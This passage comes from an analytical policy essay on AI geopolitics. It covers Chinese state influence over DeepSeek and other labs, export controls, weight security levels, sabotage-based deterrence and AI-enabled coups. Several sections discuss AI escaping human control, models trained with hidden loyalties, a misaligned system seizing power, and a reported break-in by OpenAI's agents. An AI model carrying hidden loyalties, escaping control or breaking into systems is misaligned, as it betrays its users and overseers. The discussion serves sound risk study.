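The state can also influence a company from inside. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members. In state-owned companies these organisations decide major questions, while in private ones their formal role is to carry out party policy and see that the company obeys the law. A party secretary at a private lab can pass on what officials want but has no formal right to overrule the founder. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence these secretaries have. The state sometimes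 buys a very small stake that comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

The state is also a major buyer of AI and an investor in the computing it needs. The Cairo Review reports that the agency in charge of the largest state-owned companies has pushed them to build more data centres and work with AI firms. It also reports that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions government purchases of computing, model evaluation, and a national system for monitoring computing power and directing it to users. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A lab that follows these plans will put much of its effort into products that factories and local governments can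 use, which may not be the fastest route to AGI.

### DeepSeek, 2025–2026

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the Chinese state quickly became a customer and partner. Government service systems in Guangdong and Jiangsu connected to DeepSeek's models, and all three state-owned telecoms operators began working with the company, according to Li and Xu in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*. In February, security researchers found code in the chatbot's login page that connected to infrastructure owned by China Mobile, one of the three operators (Fortune, 2025). This connection raises concerns about users' data but doesn't show that the state runs the lab.

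Reports emerged in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had taken the passports of key researchers. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* also reports that the government had advised AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials in Zhejiang, High-Flyer's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet the managers, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

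It wasn't clear at first whether the company or the authorities had ordered the travel restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that by May 2026 government agencies were requiring selected staff at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get approval before going abroad.

Officials influenced the choice of chips too. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model. The model's launch was delayed by months.

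State money came later, and there was less of it than many people expected. In May 2026, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that the government's semiconductor fund would lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round. But when the round closed in June, Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

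Outside investors in DeepSeek had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and no right to sell for five years. The only exception was a state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which put 1 billion yuan directly into the company and kept its voting rights, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. At the reported valuation of about 400 billion yuan, that bought roughly 0.25% of DeepSeek. The special terms suggest that the state wanted a vote as an owner, but its stake is far too small to outvote Liang.

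A second round followed in October. Its investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through another partnership, according to the company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile provided about 7.7% of the money, so its share of DeepSeek is

0.077 × 0.173 ≈ 1.3%.

An entity under Citic Securities, a state-backed broker, provided about the same amount, and China Telecom provided less. The largest outside investors were two private companies, Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Even if the state owned every outside investor in both rounds, it would hold only about a quarter of DeepSeek.

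### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) allowed a month for comments but required companies to register exports of these technologies immediately. They also have to register if a foreigner takes control of the technology's owner, which warns officials before a foreign company buys a Chinese lab.

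China's proposed export thresholds for large models are training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), or abilities among the top ten in the world. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) attributes these thresholds to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The compute threshold is a tenth of the level at which MacAskill's treaty would begin to restrict training, but China's rule restricts exports and does not limit domestic training.

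How a restricted model leaves China matters a great deal:

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, an app or a website | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model locally for use abroad | Within the controls |
| Exports a model trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category | Banned |

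Most of these distinctions come from the commerce ministry's explanation, which Xie and Huang (2026) reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The ministry also promised easier terms for members of WAICO, China's new international AI organisation.

Publishing weights is the only irreversible step on this list, yet it gets some of the most lenient treatment. Beijing evidently values the influence that open models bring. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. But officials who issue licences automatically can later stop. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the release of open models if it wanted to.

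According to the same state-linked account, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had completed registration within a week and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad. The Chinese government therefore gained a say over releases without blocking any models. In June, by contrast, the United States had forced two Anthropic models off the market.

### Why Beijing has less need to seize a lab

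The Cairo Review argues that formally seizing AI labs would add little to the powers Beijing already has. If officials want a lab to use domestic chips, refuse an American investor or keep a model at home, they can usually just order it to. In April 2026, Lazarus reports, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its permission. The companies still pay their own staff and compete with one another, and the state doesn't have to choose a winner. Chinese policy also formally commits the state to supporting private business, most recently in the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025.

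A seizure could also drive away the researchers the state needs, as it might in the United States. According to the Cairo Review, a nationalised Chinese lab might fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.

Heavy state direction could do the same damage more slowly. Taking researchers' passports keeps them in the country, but it gives Chinese researchers in California a good reason not to come home. Engineers who can't attend foreign conferences also learn less. The failed training runs on Huawei's chips are the clearest example of official pressure delaying a lab, though Beijing might consider a delay of a few months worthwhile if it reduces dependence on Nvidia.

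So far the damage looks modest. Luong found in March 2026 that Chinese labs had narrowed the gap with the best Western models despite having much less compute. The evidence on investment is more mixed. By Lazarus's figures, Chinese AI deals were worth $23.3 billion in 2021 and have stayed around $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024. Deals with government-linked investors rose from fewer than 10 a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025. Private investors may have retreated because they feared the government, but American restrictions and a weaker Chinese economy would also explain much of the fall. The travel restrictions are too recent to have had their full effect, since researchers take years to decide where to build a career.

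### Are Chinese labs already nationalised in all but name?

In March 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to ban DeepSeek's models, calling the lab "state-subsidized" (ForkLog, *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*). Others treat every Chinese lab as an arm of the state.

The claim is wrong about ownership, at least for DeepSeek. It is more persuasive about state control, because officials now influence who may invest in a lab, where its researchers may travel and which exports need a licence. "Soft nationalisation" is a fair description of that influence. But there is little public evidence that officials set the research agenda. According to Jiang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, which suggests that it isn't working through a ministry's list of industrial applications. DeepSeek's return to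 Nvidia also suggests that it can resist an official preference that doesn't work.

Chinese labs' military work is harder to judge. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, and contrasts this with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the NSA. The US government disagrees, and in January 2025 it put Zhipu, the lab now known abroad as Z.ai, on a trade blacklist, accusing it of helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu denied this. The same month the Pentagon added Tencent and CATL, later DeepSeek's largest outside investors, to its list of Chinese military companies. Both companies disputed their listing. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations, and that it was named more than 150 times in procurement records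 of China's armed forces and defence industry.

Those records show that the Chinese military wants DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek helped it. Anyone can download the weights, so an army contractor can build a product on them without asking the lab. The state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle running on DeepSeek in February 2025, weeks after R1's release, and that timing fits a contractor using a free download. Evidence that DeepSeek staff adapted a model for the army, or had a contract with it, would make a much stronger case that the lab helped, but the American official published none.

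A lack of public evidence is also less reassuring in China than in the United States, where Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced hundreds of pages of court documents. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. A lab that received such a request could hardly refuse publicly as Anthropic did. The best reading is probably that the army uses Chinese models widely, that the labs' own part in this is uncertain, and that the state could demand much more from them than it is known to have demanded.

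### What could bring harder measures

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider going further under five conditions.

A Chinese lab might become indispensable and then resist the state, for example by refusing military or security work, as in the Anthropic dispute. Such resistance seems unlikely to last long, because a founder who has watched what happened to Didi would probably give in early.

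A serious incident could also lead the government to tighten its control over private labs. A Chinese model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or it might spread political information that the censors couldn't contain. The government would probably respond with stricter licensing for every lab and take over only the one responsible.

War over Taiwan, or sanctions that cut off chips, would give the state a more practical reason to intervene. Chinese labs would then have to rely on the chips they already had and whatever domestic factories could make. Officials would have to ration these chips, and would therefore decide which labs could train a frontier model. The state also has clearer legal powers to intervene than an American president does. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets it requisition civilian property once it has ordered mobilisation,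 with compensation afterwards.

Beijing might also lose patience if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies with other priorities. Mythos has already had some of this effect. In July 2026 officials discussed limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that concern about American models like Mythos was one reason. Merging China's labs would pool their chips, as a national project would in America. That would help less if the Americans were ahead because they had better ideas, since China would give up the competition that produced DeepSeek.

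The last condition is losing control of compute, for instance because labs train on rented machines abroad or depend on foreign investors. Beijing has already acted on foreign investors with its April 2026 instruction.

Even in these cases, The Cairo Review expects officials to begin with compulsory access to models, controlled allocation of compute, partnerships with state companies and direct instructions, and to take formal ownership only if these measures failed. A Chinese lab could therefore come under state command while keeping its name and shareholders, and outside observers might not notice. Better signs would be that the lab suddenly stopped publishing weights, gave up its commercial customers, or moved its best researchers to a state institute.

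## Would one project be safer than several? Racing, theft and sabotage

If the United States merged its AI labs, China might merge its own in response, and both countries might develop AI faster. This complicates the usual safety argument for centralisation, which is that a project without competitors can take more care. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a scenario with several Western AGI projects to one where the government has merged them or shut down all but the leader. They think the effects are too unclear for anyone to be confident that a single project would be better.

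### Racing between Western labs

A lab that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A single project wouldn't face that pressure, but Hadshar and Davidson think the difference may be modest. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and a government could regulate several labs so that none of them gains by skipping tests. Competition also leads labs to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

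That last condition limits the benefit of competition. Customers notice a chatbot that invents its sources, but not a model that misbehaves only while doing research inside the lab. Competition therefore probably helps least with the dangers that make people want a single project.

In June 2026 the US government held back releases at two competing labs without merging them. This is weak evidence that the government could slow the race to build stronger models, because the measures did not restrict training. A rule that required all three leading labs to stop at the same level of capability would be a much better test. If they complied, there would be little reason to merge them just to stop them from racing.

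More projects also mean more chances of a disaster, which is a good reply to Hadshar and Davidson. Suppose each of three labs has a 5% chance of building a system that escapes human control. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab does so is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

A single project that was as careful as each lab would have only a 5% risk. But the labs use similar methods, so a safety technique that fails at one would probably fail at all of them. If their risks were perfectly correlated, three labs would be no more dangerous than one. In this example, the single project's advantage is therefore between zero and nine percentage points, and it disappears if the project is less careful than the labs.

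### How hard are the weights to steal?

A country that can steal the leader's model doesn't need to build its own. If there are three labs, a thief needs to get into only the one with the weakest security. A single project would have fewer security systems to get wrong and fewer models to protect, and it could probably use the government's best defences.

However, a single project would be a more valuable target. One successful theft would give China the West's best model, so Chinese agencies would have reason to try harder, and perhaps earlier, before the project's defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson add that some weaknesses grow with size. A project with 1,000 researchers has more people to bribe or blackmail than three labs with 100 each.

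The usual scale for comparing defences comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways of attacking model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate limit of the operation |
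|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

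If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence would decide the balance of power, they would make stealing it a top priority, and only SL5 security would be adequate. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that the leading labs don't publicly state their current security levels. Anthropic has described its own standard, ASL-3, which it first applied in May 2025, but it did not claim that the standard would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

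Outside experts writing in 2025 thought AI models were poorly protected against theft. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judged that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, called security at most labs "remarkably lax". These are expert judgements rather than test results.

A merger wouldn't fix this quickly. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because they need years of planning. A government project created in 2027 might therefore spend its first year or two as the world's most attractive target without adequate defences.

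The government could instead require the same high security standard of every lab. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't, though they admit they aren't security experts. A RAND study of the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries found that such a regime needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The United States already has such a regime for private nuclear plants.

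Ideas for improving AI are also worth stealing, as well as model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a researcher can give away some of these ideas in a brief conversation. Competing labs at least try to keep them from each other. If the labs merged, more people would know all of the best ideas, unless the project restricted what each group of staff could know, as General Groves wanted to do at Los Alamos.

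Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. A secret project with no customers would prevent this, but a lab could also prevent it by keeping its best model for internal use.

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement about theft. The NSA could try to steal the model weights from each AI lab, with the lab's consent, and then try to steal something comparable from a national laboratory. If it got into all three AI labs but not the national laboratory, the security case for a government project would be strong. If better-funded AI labs also kept it out, the government could protect them where they are.

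### Would China speed up?

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the labs' chips might add about a year of progress. A longer lead would leave more room to pause. Hadshar and Davidson call this somewhat paradoxical, because America would speed up to slow down later.

They give several reasons why the lead might not grow. A merged project would be more bureaucratic and might have fewer new ideas. China might centralise too, and more efficiently, or it might blockade Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. Even with a longer lead, the president might be unwilling to pause.

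Comparing one project with several on the same date also leaves out the possibility that merging could bring superintelligence sooner. If the merged project reaches it a year earlier, everyone has a year less to study how to control it. The longer lead makes people safer only if it more than makes up for that lost year.

China's response would depend partly on whether it is already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it doesn't yet appear to be, at least in public. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces the story of a race to superintelligence mostly to American sources. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

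IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests one explanation, which is that a larger share of influential people in China than in America doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. China's export controls of October 2026 and its reaction to Mythos suggest that this may be changing, but both have more to do with keeping technology in China or protecting the country than with racing to superintelligence.

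Hadshar and Davidson's worry is stronger if China isn't racing yet, because a country that has been treating AI mainly as an industrial technology has more room to speed up than one already doing everything it can. Chinese leaders would see an American Manhattan Project as a sign that Washington thought superintelligence could decide everything. China would still need chips, though, and if it couldn't get enough, a change of policy might make little difference. The best evidence would be whether Beijing moves chips from commercial uses to one or two labs after an American merger, or after Washington merely announces one.

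Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They think it would probably intensify the race with China, and wouldn't greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover or improve America's chance of being first. They put the probability of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might reasonably prefer fewer projects despite the greater danger of dictatorship. On racing and theft alone, their uncertainty seems justified, and how well the labs are regulated or the single project is run probably matters more than the number of labs.

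### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of a race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions are true, a race would be self-defeating.

If Chinese leaders expected an American system to disable their nuclear weapons, they would see the project as a threat to their country's existence. They would then have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories while their deterrent still worked, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike that they hoped wouldn't lead to nuclear war.

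Without good security, China could steal the model and the United States would lose its lead, but good security would give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this dilemma. China might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but it would have to conceal enormous buildings, their electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work.

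If AI gives its developer a decisive advantage, humans are also more likely to lose control of it. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, because other countries could catch up or intervene if AI improved gradually. A sudden jump leaves the least time to check whether the methods for controlling weaker systems still work.

This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It is weaker against somebody who wants to merge the labs for security but expects AI to improve gradually. It also doesn't show that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet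 Union, but decided against it, even though China, unlike today, couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be more likely to take such a risk if a rival were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, argues that the odds of an attack also depend on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI points out that explaining powerful AI to leaders could therefore make war more likely. But explaining it could also make them more willing to sign a treaty, so secrecy isn't obviously safer.

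### Can fear hold both countries back?

Katzke and Futerman see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, so they think a race can be avoided. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did.

In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these results only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Let *q* be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is better if

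10*q* > 2*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), so *q* > 1/9.

Each country therefore needs to be only about 11% confident in the other, and even poor inspections would be enough. But this depends heavily on valuing sole possession of superintelligence at 2. If a president valued it at 12, racing would be better at every value of *q*, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Donald Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he would value it at more than 2.

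Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier result. Suppose that whoever deploys superintelligence first has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. A simplified version of Tan's argument compares going first with letting the rival go first:

[(1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*] − [(1 − *r*)*L* − *rD*] = (1 − *r*)(*W* − *L*).

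The harm from the catastrophe, *D*, cancels out. However large it is, a country that is sure its rival will deploy has a reason to deploy first, because waiting doesn't protect it. If the country thinks it would be more careful than its rival, it expects *r* to be lower when it goes first, so fear of catastrophe gives it even more reason to hurry.

Tan contrasts this with RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which countries choose before the race starts. In that model, both can hold back if the risk from uncontrolled AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible because fear of uncontrolled AI can support an agreement while each side still thinks the other might hold back, but stops helping once each is sure the other won't.

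Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't stop a race. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the leading labs were still releasing stronger models that autumn. This fits the prediction, although an incident that killed people might have a different effect.

### When a lead calms a race and when it provokes an attack

A larger American lead could persuade China either to give up the race or to attack. In a simple example with made-up numbers, China can race, hold back or attack. Winning the race is worth 100 to China, losing is worth 0, and racing subtracts 10 from either outcome. If China has a 40% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. If America's lead reduces that chance to 10%, racing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0.

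Holding back is worth 20 to China if it trusts an American promise to share the benefits and leave China alone, but only 5 if it doesn't. An attack has a 50% chance of destroying the American lead, which would leave an even race worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. If the attack fails, China gets a war worth −20. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−20) = 10.

| China's choice | Small American lead, promise trusted | Large lead, promise trusted | Large lead, promise not trusted |
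|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Attack | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best option | Race | Hold back | Attack |

The larger lead makes racing unattractive to China, but China will hold back rather than attack only if the leader has also made losing tolerable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could do this, such as by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows, or using hardware to prevent its AI from having certain abilities. An international project might offer similar reassurance.

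Theft also changes the example, because if China can steal the American model, its chance of winning might stay at 40% however large the official lead is, and it would keep racing. Better security would prevent this, but China might then attack if it didn't trust the promise, which is the dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe.

Putting the whole project on one site could make an attack more tempting. If the chance of success rose to 75%, attacking would be worth 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × (−20) = 25, and China would attack even if it trusted the promise. Spreading the chips over many protected sites could reduce the chance of success to 25%. An attack would then be worth −5, and China would not attack even if it distrusted the promise. A single organisation could spread its chips this way, though doing so makes theft easier.

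By outside estimates, the American lead was only six or seven months in 2025 and early 2026. That would put the two countries in the first column, where China races. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't racing, the most likely explanation is that its leaders don't yet think winning is worth anywhere near 100.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that if each country can wreck the other's AI project and has said when it would, neither will try to dominate the other by building superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

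Sabotage could begin with covert interference that spoils a training run. If the project continued, the sabotage could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The countries would tell each other about these steps in advance, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection to prevent an attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line under which no country may let a huge fleet of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human involvement.

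MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI mostly lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including an obvious trigger, visible missiles and near-certain retaliation. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Its opponent might misjudge its progress, and the victim of an attack could rebuild or move the training elsewhere. The United States might also deter China from attacking by threatening severe retaliation.

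Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed perfectly precise red lines. The United States hasn't said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the project stops either way. Other critics argue that halting a project voluntarily leaves a country about as badly off as having it destroyed, so the threat gives the country little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would at least slow the project and force its owner to spend money on defence rather than research.

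These are fair replies, but past sabotage suggests that such delays can be short. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme in secret. An AI project that survived an attack might likewise become harder to detect.

Visibility is the weakest part of the plan. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that AI could go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Either way, rivals have to notice when it starts, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that they can't observe AI progress well enough. The best recent evidence supports this. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR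 could say only that the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, and a foreign spy would presumably know less.

Deterrence by sabotage would also be hard to maintain against a single, heavily protected project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that security has to be strong enough to keep weights from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough to let rival states watch and interfere. SL5 security is meant to keep those states out too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Several less secure labs would be easier to sabotage by milder means, but also easier to steal from.

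As far as is publicly known, neither Washington nor Beijing has said which AI activity it would attack. The two governments could, without threatening anyone, test whether MAIM is workable. Each could let the other's inspectors watch a few data centres from outside for a month and guess whether each was training new models, serving customers or running automated research. If the inspectors often guessed wrong, a policy of bombing data centres on similar evidence would be reckless.

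## Which arrangement best prevents a seizure of power?

The people who run an AI project might use it to take over their own country. Hadshar and Davidson oppose merging the Western labs mainly because they think a merger would make this easier.

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed help from many people. In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers went on strike all over Germany. Kapp gave up after four days. The men who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 ran the Soviet ministries, but the KGB's special forces wouldn't storm the Russian parliament for them. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a plotter wouldn't need their cooperation.

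*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, even if nobody had planned a coup. Oil states, a partial precedent, are less often democratic than other countries, although political scientists dispute how much of this is due to the oil.

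### Three risk factors

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three things that would make a seizure of power easier: AI loyal to particular leaders, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A president who replaced soldiers with machines could require the machines to obey the president personally rather than the law. When a human officer refuses an illegal order, others may refuse too, and leaders know this, but a million copies of one model will probably all respond to the order in the same way.

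Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. A lab's chief executive or a foreign spy might train a model to serve one person while appearing to work normally for everyone else. The armed forces could then buy thousands of copies of the model without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. If AI systems help train their successors, they might also pass the loyalty on without anyone adding it again.

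Exclusive access to the best AI would help a small group seize power even if every model on the market were honest. The group would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, none of whom would leak the plan. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas most attacks only destroy an enemy's weapons.

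In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. But the paper is about rogue AI, which would start without an army, whereas a head of state already has one.

Plotters would also take a large risk, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, with few people left who could restrain it. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a misaligned system could then very easily take power for itself.

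### Who is best placed in each arrangement?

The table applies the three factors to the United States. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Who might seize power | Openly loyal AI | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state with a national project | High | High | High | Congress and the courts, probably with weaker AI |
| Chief executive of a private lab | Low | High | High if the lab is far ahead | The government and rival labs |
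| Leader of the dominant country in an international project | Medium | Medium | Medium | Partners with vetoes and kill switches |
| Officials who supervise companies | Medium | Medium | Low | Labs that refuse, and the courts |

**A head of state with a national project** already commands the armed forces, and could present AI that obeys the president as a normal part of that command. Congress and the courts would have no rival lab to hire to check the project's work. Hadshar and Davidson add that a president has limited time, so a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than each of several projects would. A government that seized one lab and left its competitors running would be less dangerous, unless that lab was far ahead.

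A president could seize power without an obvious coup by replacing officials with AI one agency at a time, and each step might be legal. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of classic coups.

**A chief executive** starts from a much weaker position. No company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, and the government can send police to a data centre. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes two ways a lab might overcome this weakness. If its AI became far better than anyone else's, the police and the army might have to rely on it for protection, even though it secretly obeyed the company. Or the lab could keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

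The second route would require the government to miss a great deal. It is most plausible if officials can't see how labs use their models internally, and the June 2026 order doesn't cover internal use. Wider share ownership wouldn't help much. Even if it reduces inequality, founders can still keep most of the votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do at Alphabet.

To seize power, the leader of an international project's dominant member would have to get past foreign governments as well as domestic opponents. In MacAskill's plan, choosing the AI's loyalties is a major decision, so the other founders could refuse to approve a model that obeyed the American president. But a veto is little protection against a hidden loyalty unless the partners have their own engineers on the team that trains the model. They would also need to use the strongest model themselves, and the United States could probably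 refuse to allow that.

**Officials who supervise companies** can influence the people who own the models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that every American body now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, which also awards contracts, enforces antitrust law and licenses chip exports. That branch has good reason to look for a model that secretly favours a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president. Labs might even adjust their models to please officials without being told to.

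Still, a corrupt official would have to influence several labs, and any one of them could refuse and go to court, as Anthropic did. On this measure, private labs under oversight look best, as long as no lab gets far ahead and the overseers don't all answer to the president. An international project looks better than a national one if the partners have some power beyond their votes.

*New 80k problem profile* reports that people who worry about deliberate seizures disagree about whether a lab's chief executive or a head of state is the greater danger. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what its controllers intend. In this estimate, more than half of the risk involves a head of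 government. Company leaders acting without one account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own government can see them becoming powerful and stop them.

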